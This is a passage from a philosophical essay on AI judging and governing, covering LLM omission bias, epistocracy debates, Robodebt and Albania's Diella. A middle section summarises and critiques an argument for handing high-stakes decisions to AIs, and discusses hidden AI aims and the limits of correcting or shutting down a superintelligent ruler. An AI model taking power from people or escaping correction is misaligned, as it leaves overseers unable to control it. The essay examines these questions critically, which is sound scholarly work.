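The strongest objection to this argument is that she has to choose a sentence anyway. If she gives the gambler six months and the father two, she has treated the difference in motive as worth four months. Refusing to state a rate of exchange can also be wasteful. Suppose she keeps one parent in prison for three extra months to deter some amount of theft, but refuses to keep another parent in prison for one extra month, which would deter just as much. Reversing both decisions would leave deterrence unchanged and give the children two more months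 with their parents in total.

This doesn't prove that there was a correct rate before she chose. Raz thought that when reasons don't settle a choice, a person can reasonably choose either option, and the choice isn't a measurement. The supposed saving also takes a parent away from one child for the benefit of another, which the first child has no reason to regard as a gain. But an algorithm could still rule out any sentence that is worse than another in every respect and leave the judge to choose among the rest. She has no scale for that choice either, so the algorithm's lack of one isn't a reason to think she will choose better.

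A more practical worry is that an algorithm will hide how divided people are. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared language models with people on detailed real-life dilemmas. The models' judgements matched people's when people largely agreed with each other. On divisive cases, the models failed to reproduce the range of human opinion and relied on a narrower set of values. Prompting them to consider more values reduced the gap substantially, so part of the problem may be easy to fix.

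### Reckoning and judgement

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, often by turning what people typed into questions. He was alarmed that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. Another computer scientist, John McCarthy, had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum responded that it was obscene even to ask. He was willing to suppose that a computer might reach the same decisions as a judge, but it would do so without having lived a human life. Since nobody knew how to make computers wise, he wrote, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

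The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith developed a related view in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what computers do "reckoning", which means manipulating representations without any commitment to whether the world is as they represent it. Judgment, in his sense, is careful thought by someone who is answerable to the world and cares how things turn out. A reckoning system could associate the words "daughter" and "medicine" with shorter sentences. A judge would also understand that the file is supposed to describe an actual girl, that it may be wrong about her, and that a mistake would be terrible. Smith thinks current approaches to AI are a long way from judgment, but he doesn't claim that only humans could ever have it.

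These writers share an argument with three premises. Judging a person well requires caring whether the judgement is right; only a being to whom things matter can care; and nothing matters to a computer. If all three are true, a computer can't judge the father well, however good its calculations are.

Most objections are to the first premise. The father cares about the sentence and the reasons for it. If both are sound, it matters little to him whether the decision-maker cared, and a judge who cares deeply but gets it wrong will still separate him from his daughter. Smith also concedes that people often fall short of judgment as he describes it.

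Caring may still lead to better decisions, because people who care will check an odd detail or notice when a case is unlike earlier ones. A system that only reproduces good answers might do well until an unfamiliar case comes up. A good answer doesn't show whether a model has reasoned about a moral question or repeated patterns from its training. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes up their distinction between moral performance (giving acceptable answers) and moral competence (the capacity to give them for the right reasons). One way to look for the difference is to reword a question and see whether the model's answer is still good.

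### How people rate a model's advice

People rate AI's moral advice highly. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. They rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but there was no significant difference in nuance.

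Ordinary readers might miss flaws that a specialist would catch. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, therefore included academics and clergy with experience in ethics, as well as business students and members of the public. They used 20 of Appiah's columns published after GPT-4's release, and gave GPT-4 an example of his writing to keep its style from revealing the source. People who rated one piece of advice at a time found GPT-4's advice and Appiah's about equally useful. When others had to choose between the two, they preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 took part in that comparison, and the result was compatible with no preference.

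People may rate AI moral advice highly partly because it is well written. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues this about an earlier study, in which people preferred GPT-4's moral explanations to those of undergraduates. Giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's prose reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Advice can also be useful to a newspaper reader because it is kind and clear, but a judge deciding how long to imprison someone needs correct advice.

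### The same dilemma in different words

Models do worse when researchers test their consistency. In an example from 404 Media, a person is on an important call when their roommate needs help. A model tends to answer no when asked whether to leave the call and help, and no again when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) studied this pattern, which combines a preference for "no" with omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing. People have omission bias too, but it was stronger in the models. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the researchers suspect that the pattern comes from the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

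*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a friend is ready to put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, he waits for your instruction, and the question is whether to tell him to go ahead. In the second, he will do it unless you stop him, and the question is whether to stop him. Anyone with a settled view about the deer should answer yes to one question and no to the other. A model that answers no to both lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second.

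| | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

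A model that answered at random would choose inaction both times in a quarter of cases and action both times in another quarter, whereas most of these models lean clearly towards inaction. The larger model in each family did so less, which is some reason to expect better results from today's strongest systems, none of which was tested. The dilemmas were also unusually difficult, because Lee and colleagues kept only those on which a model reached opposite conclusions when playing different schools of moral philosophy. Omission bias averaged about 17% in a random sample of their scenarios, compared with 30% in the chosen set. Prompting models to consider moral principles before answering reduced the bias, though it sometimes made them lean towards action instead.

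This could decide the father's case. One court might ask a model whether to send him to prison. Another might have a guideline that recommends prison and ask the model whether to set it aside. If the model answered no both times, he would avoid prison in the first court and go to prison in the second, so whoever wrote the guideline would in effect have chosen his sentence.

Even smaller changes can matter. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes such as labelling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026), which is otherwise optimistic about models, cites a finding that irrelevant emotional details can shift their moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. These results are what one would expect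 if Smith were right that models lack the kind of commitment he describes, though they don't prove it.

### Judgement by someone who could face punishment

The fourth argument would apply even if a model always chose the right sentence:

1. To punish someone is to condemn him and deliberately take away part of his life.
2. Whoever does this to him owes him an understanding of what it means.
3. Only someone who could lose such things can understand it.
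4. So only such a being should sentence him.

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, argued in *The Daily Telegraph* in June 2026 that judges need empathy with people's "failings and their follies", according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. He thinks judges' impressions and their moral and emotional responses are an important part of the job. But he is happy for AI to summarise documents in a complicated fraud case.

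Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson come closer to premise 3 in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves. Juries are the clearest example, since a juror who convicts the father, unlike a language model, could be a defendant next year.

In practice, defendants rarely get what they are entitled to under this argument. In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), the US Supreme Court noted that guilty pleas accounted for 97% of federal convictions and 94% of state convictions, so few people who are convicted face a jury. A judge still sentences those who plead guilty, but in a crowded court the judge may have only a few minutes for each. Most judges have never been in prison and have to imagine what it is like. Someone who accepts premise 2 can answer that defendants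 are still entitled to this treatment even when they don't get it, and that the remedy is to give judges more time.

If no one will pay for that time, the father may have to choose between five minutes with a tired judge and a model that reads every page. It would be strange to deny him the model for the sake of his own dignity, particularly if it was more likely to keep him out of prison. The argument is more convincing if he can either insist on being judged by a person or give that up.

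Sumption also predicts that people will accept adverse decisions less readily from a machine. Meincke and colleagues provide some evidence about advice. In their main experiment, 72.6% of participants said before seeing any advice that they wanted it from a human expert instead of an AI. Among those who read both pieces of advice, 53.2% preferred the human's when the sources were labelled and 46.3% when they were not. Resistance to AI therefore fell considerably once people had read its advice. But these participants had nothing to lose, and someone sentenced to prison might be harder to persuade.

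### Do experts show wisdom?

All four arguments assume that human judges have something to offer that algorithms lack. Wisdom has no accepted test, as Chang admits, so the evidence is indirect, and much of it reflects poorly on human judges.

Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006) had German legal professionals choose a sentence for a shoplifter after rolling a pair of dice loaded to total either 3 or 9. Those who rolled a 9 gave about eight months on average, and those who rolled a 3 gave about five. The study was small, but the difference it found can't be justified as mercy, because it came from the dice.

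Training in ethics doesn't seem to protect people from irrelevant influences. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) found that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's, even when the researchers encouraged them to reflect. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) found that ethics professors were more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is wrong, but about as likely to have eaten it at their last evening meal. Aristotle didn't consider people wise if they failed to act on their correct opinions.

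To examine how philosophers analyse moral problems, Zhu and Lazar used MoReBench, a collection of dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of points that a good answer should cover. Models had done poorly when asked to discuss the dilemmas, so Zhu and Lazar asked them to write checklists too. Claude Opus 4.6's checklists covered 89% of what was in the philosophers', while its ordinary answers had scored 71%. Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, the philosophers missed more than twice as many of the models' considerations as the models missed of theirs. Of the points on the philosophers' checklists, 44% broke the project's own requirement of generality.

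The coverage figure is less impressive than it looks. Mistral 7B, a small, old model, scored 86%, higher than the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the test probably doesn't measure anything very demanding. Listing considerations is also the easier part of moral reasoning. Almost anyone could list the daughter's health, the employer's loss and fairness to the gambler, but it is harder to decide how much each should count. Zhu and Lazar agree that weighing considerations takes more skill than identifying them.

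The federal judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment may have been showing mercy or just ignoring the law when they favoured the sympathetic defendant over precedent, so it would be hard to conclude from this that judges are wise and models aren't. The evidence does show that neither being a judge nor having a philosophy degree guarantees steady moral judgement. Anyone who defends human discretion on grounds of wisdom therefore needs more evidence than the judge's title.

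### Handing decisions to morally reflective AIs

If people are this unreliable, perhaps they should aim to build something wiser and let it decide. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, defends this view. The author is a pseudonymous blogger who wrote the essay as a visitor at Forethought, a research organisation. In outline, the argument is:

1. High-stakes decisions should go to whoever will make them best.
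2. Future AIs could surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed.
3. People who only take advice from AIs will ignore it when it is strange or inconvenient.
4. So people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions.

This is very close to Plato's case for the philosopher-king, except that the ruler's character comes from designers rather than from decades of education. "Reflective" means that the AIs would change their values in response to good arguments. Bentham's Bulldog thinks making today's values permanent would be a disaster, since nearly every past society approved of things that now seem monstrous. If there are moral truths, the AIs should look for them. If there aren't, they should follow a compromise between the views people would hold after careful reflection, like a parliament in which each view has seats in proportion to its support.

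The proposal has six conditions:

- There must be strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly pursuing other aims.
- They must be good at philosophy and willing to change their minds.
- They must not try to make their current values permanent.
- Their preferences must be stable, and change only for good reasons.
- They must be intelligent enough for the decisions they take over, and vastly superior to people before they take over most of them.
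- They must first prove themselves on less important decisions, such as running a company, and then spend a period advising people on important ones.

Current models don't meet these conditions, as Bentham's Bulldog accepts. A model whose answer about the deer changes with the wording fails the fourth.

A natural objection to letting wise AIs decide is that people could get most of the benefit by consulting them and keeping the final say. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to giving a beginner a veto over chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. For example, if AIs concluded that people should care far more about the suffering of wild animals, most people would probably ignore them, just as many people who think eating meat is wrong still eat it.

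Everyone can see that Carlsen wins at chess, but ethics has no final score. Plato's comparison of ruling to draughts had the same problem. Bentham's Bulldog suggests designing benchmarks and asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. Both would help to identify skilful arguers, but they would help least with the advice that is supposed to justify handing decisions to AIs, which most people, perhaps including the philosophers, think is wrong. They might not be able to tell whether an AI had discovered a moral truth or made a subtle mistake.

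A company or government might build an AI that serves its own interests, so Bentham's Bulldog suggests an international project, or requiring AIs from several companies to agree. Agreement would be less reassuring if the models shared blind spots, as models often do. Because a handover might be hard to undo, Bentham's Bulldog also recommends a legal process for taking power back. In reply to the complaint that people would lose their say, the blogger says that the quality of decisions may matter more than who makes them, and that humans could keep control of the solar system while AIs decide what happens in the rest of space.

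Chang starts from a similar point but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Chang thinks that because people disagree about values and revise them over time, an AI should recognise hard cases and pass them to a legitimate process that humans control. When the humans are wrong, this approach gives up the moral progress that Bentham's Bulldog hopes for. However, it doesn't require anyone to certify an AI as wise.

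An AI judge that revised its values would raise a problem even if every revision were an improvement. Suppose it concluded on Monday that nobody should go to prison for stealing medicine a child needed. A father whose hearing was on Tuesday would go free, while a man it had jailed for the same thing the week before would still be in prison. The AI would also, in effect, have changed the law without the legislature.

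## Authority: whether better decisions give a right to decide

Suppose a court's algorithm made better decisions than any judge, both about what an offender deserves and about what he will do next, and nobody seriously disputed its record. Plato would have made it the judge, because he argued that those who know what is good should hold power. But a defendant could agree that the algorithm was right about his sentence and still ask why he has to obey it.

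### "What makes you boss?"

Political philosophers call rule by those who know best epistocracy. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher sets out the argument for it, following the philosopher David Estlund:

1. Political decisions can be better or worse by a standard that doesn't depend on how people reached them.
2. Some people know better than others which decisions are better.
3. If there are such people, decisions are more likely to be legitimate when they hold all or most of the power.
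4. So power should go to them.

Estlund accepts premises 1 and 2 and rejects premise 3. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he calls the step from knowledge to power the expert/boss fallacy, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A neighbour who is a financial adviser may know that you should sell your car, and she is welcome to tell you so, but she has no right to sell it for you, even if you would end up better off.

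On Estlund's view, she lacks a justification that every qualified point of view could accept. "Qualified" excludes people whose views are crazy or vicious, but it includes many people who disagree with each other. Even if one religion is true, that doesn't entitle its believers to coerce reasonable people who doubt it. Estlund thinks claims to political wisdom face the same difficulty. If graduates got extra votes because they know more, other citizens could reasonably suspect that graduates, who tend to be richer, also share biases that nobody has identified yet. This would count as a qualified objection even if the suspicion were wrong.

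An algorithm that makes a narrow prediction could meet this requirement more easily than a philosopher-king could. Anyone can count missed court dates, so a reasonable defendant who sees good evidence that a score predicts them better than judges do has little reason to deny it. But counting can't show how much a missed court date matters compared with a month in jail.

The economist Bryan Caplan disagrees with Estlund in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006). He says that "because I know best", if true, is a better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us", and that the acceptability requirement comes close to a circular defence of democracy. Someone who believes in rule by experts doesn't accept majority rule. If that view counts as qualified, democracy fails the requirement too. If it doesn't, the requirement looks as if Estlund designed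 it for democracy to pass.

Estlund's best answer is that democracy doesn't require anyone to accept that other people are their betters. In a passage that Landa and Pevnick (2019) quote, he grants that a majority rules over a minority, but says that epistocracy adds an "invidious comparison" between rulers and ruled. That is a good reason to require experts, rather than the majority, to justify having power, but it doesn't show that no expert could ever do so.

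*Authority and Expertise*, by the philosopher Daniel Viehoff, reaches a similar conclusion without the acceptability requirement. Viehoff thinks an expert's authority can be justified only as a remedy for other people's unreliability, and only if obeying the expert doesn't raise largely the same problems. Someone who is bad at choosing investments may do well to obey an adviser, unless he is just as bad at choosing advisers. Checking a bail score's record is much easier than predicting who will miss court, so a judge can sensibly defer to the score. But someone who is unsure what justice requires will probably be just as unsure which AI understands it. In *Political Authority and Expertise*, Fabienne Peter adds that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has sufficiently robust expertise.

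### Defences of rule by the competent

Jason Brennan's *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) compares voters with a jury. If jurors convict a man after ignoring the evidence, or because they dislike his religion, most people would say the state has no right to enforce the verdict. Voters, like jurors, make high-stakes decisions that the state imposes by force. Brennan concludes that citizens have a right to competent decision-makers, that universal suffrage violates this right, and that in most cases only people with enough political competence should vote.

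He denies that this is the expert/boss fallacy, which he defines, in a passage quoted in Caplan's post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, as thinking that expertise is a sufficient reason to hold power over others. He argues instead that incompetence is a sufficient reason not to hold power. He concedes that epistocracy seems to fail Estlund's requirement but considers it less unjust than democracy with universal suffrage.

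A defendant could use Brennan's argument against a bail judge. Someone jailed because of the kind of systematic mistake that Rambachan found in New York has much the same complaint as the man with the careless jury. But proving a judge unfit doesn't settle who should decide instead, and the court could appoint a better judge. The right is also to a competent decision, not to the best one available. If judges get 80% of cases right and a program gets 85%, the judges are still competent, so the program's higher accuracy doesn't give it a right to replace them.

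Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, offers a narrower argument, which gives AI power over means but not over ends:

1. People should judge policies by their society's fundamental values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what those values are.
2. Society should adopt the policies that do best by those values.
3. In some areas of science, engineering and economics, AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies.
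4. So AI should have the power to do so.

Premise 3 is an assumption about the future. Sætra explores what would follow from it by imagining a magical decision box of unknown origin. People give it goals and constraints, and it returns policies. Tests show that it does much better than human experts and makes no major errors, but nobody can work out how. If nobody made the box, he sees no reason for any particular group to object to its rule.

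Real AI systems do have makers, who often seek profit, so Sætra adds conditions. People must keep democratic control of society's goals, a human council must supervise the system, and people must be able to step in when it fails, as many models did when Covid-19 changed everyone's behaviour. One objection is that citizens need to take part in politics. Sætra replies that few do now, and that more might join a debate about basic values than one about the details of tax law. Another objection is that computers shouldn't make decisions affecting human wellbeing. He replies that this would rule out even a car's brake assistance.

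The weak point in Sætra's proposal is the line between ends and means. People who agree on the aims of the British liver score can still disagree about how many years it should count. An AI told to increase both equality and growth would face a similar choice with every tax rate it set. Sætra agrees that technical issues are also political. His council would therefore have to review detailed choices as well as fundamental values, and it would end up making much of the policy itself.

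### The threat of algocracy

Danaher thinks a system with excellent results could still lack legitimacy. He calls a system of government an algocracy if algorithms organise its information and decisions in ways that limit what people can do within it. Most critics worry that such systems collect data secretly. Danaher worries more about opacity, which means that people can't understand how the system works even if nobody is hiding anything. His argument is:

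1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. So this reliance threatens legitimacy.

Danaher illustrates premise 2 with Amazon's warehouses. A person stocking shelves would put books with books, but Amazon's program puts each item wherever there is space, so a novel might sit next to a frying pan. This wastes less space, and the workers know what the program is for, but they can no longer find anything without it. Danaher fears that public decisions could come to depend on programs in the same way, one sensible step at a time. A citizen might know that a program picks out likely tax evaders but not why it picked her. Danaher thinks that isn't enough, because people must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind a decision that the state forces on them.

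Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should give up algorithms, since better results and less bias also count in favour of a procedure. As one remedy, he considers giving everyone a personal algorithm that helps them understand the official ones. Language models have made this much easier than it was in 2016. But his objection still has force, because most people can't build or check such an assistant and would have to trust whoever did.

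One reply is that human experts are often just as opaque. The intensive care nurses who detected infections early couldn't say at first how they did it. Romain Cadario, Chiara Longoni and Carey Morewedge (2021) found that people thought they understood a doctor's way of identifying skin cancer better than an algorithm's, although they understood both about equally poorly. Danaher answers that dependence on experts is a compromise, not something to cherish, and that algorithms could make this dependence worse. Sætra counters that AI would still be an improvement if it produced better results and left everything else the same.

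On opacity alone, Sætra has the stronger argument. But patients who can't follow a doctor's reasoning can still ask questions, get a second opinion or complain to a regulator, and a government that replaced doctors with a program might not keep those protections. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. So it helps to ask what people could demand from a system they can't fully understand.

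### Reasons, answerability and authorisation

One demand is that decisions come with reasons people can contest. To contest a decision, a person has to know which facts it rests on and why they count against her, and someone has to change the decision if she shows that either is wrong. A point scale makes this easy. If it gave her two points for a missed court date, she can produce a hospital record showing why she missed it. Loomis could check the answers about his past, but not how COMPAS weighed them.

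A language model can write a reason for any decision, but that reason may have had little to do with the result. Suppose a model refuses a visa and writes that the applicant's savings are too low. An official could raise the savings in the file and run the model again. If it still refuses, low savings can't have been the whole reason. Nobody can rerun a human official's decision this way, so a model's decision could be easier to contest than a person's, if the applicant can insist on the test.

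People can also demand that someone answer for errors. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in dividing accountability into three parts: outsiders can see what an institution did, make it justify itself, and impose consequences. A program can't be punished, so the consequences have to fall on a person or a company. Sætra suggests the system's producers or the supervising council he proposes. Whoever is held accountable needs the power to change the system and enough information to know when to change it. If a hospital manager is responsible for a program that only the seller can alter, punishing the manager may satisfy angry patients but won't correct the program.

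The remaining demand is that the people subject to the decisions authorise them. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines an AI called Landru that follows public opinion closely and writes better laws than politicians do. Politicians come to adopt whatever it proposes, and eventually the public votes to do without politicians. Slater thinks something is missing even if Landru passes exactly the laws that well-informed citizens would have chosen. He compares Landru to an assistant who orders new furniture without asking. The employer can feel wronged even if she was about to order the same furniture. Slater would let AI draft policies as long as the community authorises them, perhaps by a vote, and can understand them well enough to know what it is authorising.

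This may ask too much, because voters and even legislators approve many laws without reading the details. A more realistic version would require a law that defines what the system may decide and within what limits, and a legislature that can take the power back. But an asylum seeker has no vote in the country that decides her claim, so its legislature can't authorise the system on her behalf as it can for citizens. Reasons and answerability therefore matter even more to her.

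### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed to meet any of these demands. From 2015 to 2019 the government used it to look for welfare overpayments. The law based welfare payments on a person's income in each fortnight. Robodebt took income figures from the tax office, which often covered a whole year, and assumed that the person had earned the average amount in every fortnight. Unless the person proved otherwise, the government demanded money back.

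Suppose a student earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Her income for the year was $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. Robodebt would treat her as having earned $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no job, and would bill her for benefits she was entitled to.

In 2021 the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of it. In July 2023 a Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its witnesses included two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

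People had little chance to contest the reasons. The early letters didn't explain the averaging properly and left out the phone number of the team handling the scheme. To clear themselves, people had to find payslips, sometimes years old, although the government had never established that they owed anything.

Nobody answered for the errors while they were happening. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department kept averaging and didn't appeal, though an appeal could have produced a binding public judgment. The Royal Commission later found that Scott Morrison, the responsible minister when the government approved the scheme, had allowed Cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation. Morrison rejected the finding.

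Parliament hadn't authorised the method. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that this kind of averaging didn't comply with the law. The government conceded this only in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato. It later paid $112 million in compensation to settle a class action, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another $475 million.

Robodebt decided badly, so it can't show what would be wrong with a system that decides well. Its calculation wasn't opaque in Danaher's sense either, because anyone can follow a division by 26. But even a much more accurate scheme would have needed the same safeguards. If it had been right about 99% of those 433,000 people, more than 4,000 would still have received a false debt, and they would have needed a way to prove they didn't owe the money.

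### Delegating to something that knows more

Governments already delegate decisions to agencies that know more than they do. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) looks at what US administrative law, which controls such agencies, could teach people who want AI systems to help govern AI. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be very explicit if it delegates a question of major importance. Before making a rule, an agency has to publish a proposal and consider the public's comments. A court can then check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than ones invented later, even though the court may be unable to tell whether, for example, a limit on a pollutant is correct.

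Caputo suggests, for example, that an AI could propose how capable a new model must be before its developer has to run a full set of safety tests. The AI would work under clear instructions, and an accountable person might still decide whether to adopt its proposal. Critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI may need closer human direction.

Courts can learn something from an agency's record partly because a thorough one takes work to produce, but an AI could write one for any conclusion in minutes. Caputo hopes that researchers will be able to check an AI's true reasons by inspecting its internal workings and the reasoning it writes out before answering, perhaps more fully than anyone can check an official's. If those methods prove unreliable, the requirement to give reasons will protect people less than it does now.

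Rost asks what would happen if the gap in ability between rulers and ruled became enormous. A legislature can supervise a central bank because legislators, with some help, can follow the bank's arguments and judge its results. Rost thinks theories of government have always assumed this rough equality. He explores what happens without it by testing an imagined superintelligence with limited powers against six requirements: legitimacy, accountability, the ability to correct or shut down the system, freedom from arbitrary power, limits on its scope, and resilience under stress.

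He finds structural failures on four of the six. Better institutions might solve two of these, by limiting the system's scope and making the arrangement resilient. He thinks the other two need new theory. If citizens can't follow the system's reasons, nobody can justify its power to them in terms they could accept. And if they can't effectively challenge it, they are dominated even if it treats them well, as a slave is by a kind master.

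The checks also stop being independent of each other if no one can understand the ruler's actions. A court may catch something about a central bank that a parliamentary committee missed, but both have to understand what the bank did. Without that understanding, the court, the committee and the voters all fail for the same reason, and a fourth body of the same kind wouldn't help.

Rost's analysis is conceptual and probably applies less to some tasks than to others, because people can often check an answer they couldn't have found. A patient knows whether the treatment stopped the pain, and a mathematician can verify a proof she would never have thought of. The argument is strongest where results take decades to appear or where people disagree about what a good result is, as they do with most sentencing and economic policy.

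### Whether people accept decisions by AI

One of Sætra's objections is that people won't regard a government as legitimate if they take no part in it. This is a prediction about acceptance, which isn't the same as legitimacy, since people have accepted plenty of tyrants. But acceptance still matters, because people are less likely to comply with a court whose decisions they think are unfair.

Many Americans object to the use of algorithms in high-stakes decisions. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 56% called it unacceptable to use automated risk scores for people up for parole, and 68% said the same of financial scores built from many kinds of consumer data. In another Pew survey, published in 2023, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. Dutch respondents were more favourable in a 2020 study by Theo Araujo and colleagues,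 often rating decisions by AI at least as highly as those of human experts.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked people to rate the fairness of legal proceedings before a human judge or an AI. People rated the human's proceedings as fairer, but the gap narrowed when the AI held a hearing and when its decision was easier to interpret. In some comparisons, people thought an AI court was no less fair than a human one. The human judge's advantage came more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether the AI had let the parties speak or understood their point of view. Some of the resistance to AI judges may therefore fade when people see good evidence of an AI's accuracy. A court could also narrow the gap dishonestly, by holding a hearing that makes no difference to the decision.

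Evidence that a computer is accurate doesn't always persuade people to use it. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered students a free stress assessment and told all of them that the provider had been right in 82% to 85% of earlier cases. When the provider was a doctor, 40% signed up, compared with 26% when it was a computer. The researchers traced this resistance to a belief that a computer would overlook what was unique about each patient. This belief resembles the argument that judges should decide sentences because each case has its own particulars.

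Gizem Yalcin and colleagues (2022) found that people were less pleased when an algorithm, rather than a person, accepted them, for example by approving a loan application. The difference was smaller for rejections. People seem to take a person's acceptance as a judgement of their own merits, and to find it harder to see an algorithm's that way. The participants in all these studies were answering surveys or had little at stake, so the studies can't show how someone would react to a prison sentence.

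People may also accept AI decisions without knowing it. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* (2024) reports that clerks in Poland questioned fewer than 1% of an AI's recommendations for allocating resources to maximise employment. A jobseeker there might reasonably have thought a clerk was deciding.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would take over decisions on public tenders and make them completely free of corruption. Diella had begun earlier that year as an assistant on the government's public services website. The appointment relies on Aristotle's point that a rule has no desires, so nobody can bribe it.

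The opposition called Diella's appointment unconstitutional, and the legal position was odd. Albanian ministers have to be adult citizens, and the president's decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running Diella, so someone was legally accountable for it. Its reasons for a decision looked harder to contest. The government gave no details at the time of what human oversight there would be or how it would prevent someone from manipulating the system.

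In December 2025, the head of the state agency that developed Diella was placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The prosecutors' allegations concerned the agency's own contracts, not decisions by Diella.

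## What happens when a person can overrule the algorithm

Few governments have announced, as Albania's has, that an algorithm would decide. Most courts and hospitals that use algorithms keep a human in the loop, meaning a judge or doctor can change the output before it takes effect. The hope is that the person and the algorithm make up for each other's weaknesses. The algorithm treats the same facts the same way, and the person notices things the data leave out, such as that a defendant missed his court date because he was in the hospital. But the person can also override the algorithm when it is right.

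### When an override pays

A doctor who overrules an algorithm's yes-or-no answers improves the results only if more than half of the answers they reverse were wrong. This is harder when the algorithm is more accurate.

Let a be the algorithm's accuracy, h the share of its wrong answers that the doctor reverses, and f the share of its correct answers that she reverses. She corrects (1 − a) × h of all cases and spoils a × f of them, so her overrides help only if

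h / f > a / (1 − a)

A doctor who can overrule an algorithm that is right 80% of the time will make decisions more accurate only if she is more than four times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a correct one. The threshold rises to nine times if the algorithm is right 90% of the time, and to 99 times if it is right 99% of the time. With the same skill, she could therefore improve on a mediocre algorithm's decisions but make a better algorithm's decisions less accurate.

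This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose a judge detains 100 people whom the algorithm would have released, and 40 of them would have offended. She has made 60 new mistakes and prevented 40. But if her court considers a needless detention half as bad as a missed offence, the 60 needless detentions are only as bad as 30 missed offences, and the overrides were worthwhile because they prevented 40. So if a study finds more mistakes after overrides, the reason may be only that judges and the algorithm's designers weigh the two kinds of mistake differently.

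### Bail judges who depart from the score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found a way to separate judges' skill from their values. They studied 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where a point scale recommended releasing or detaining each defendant. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

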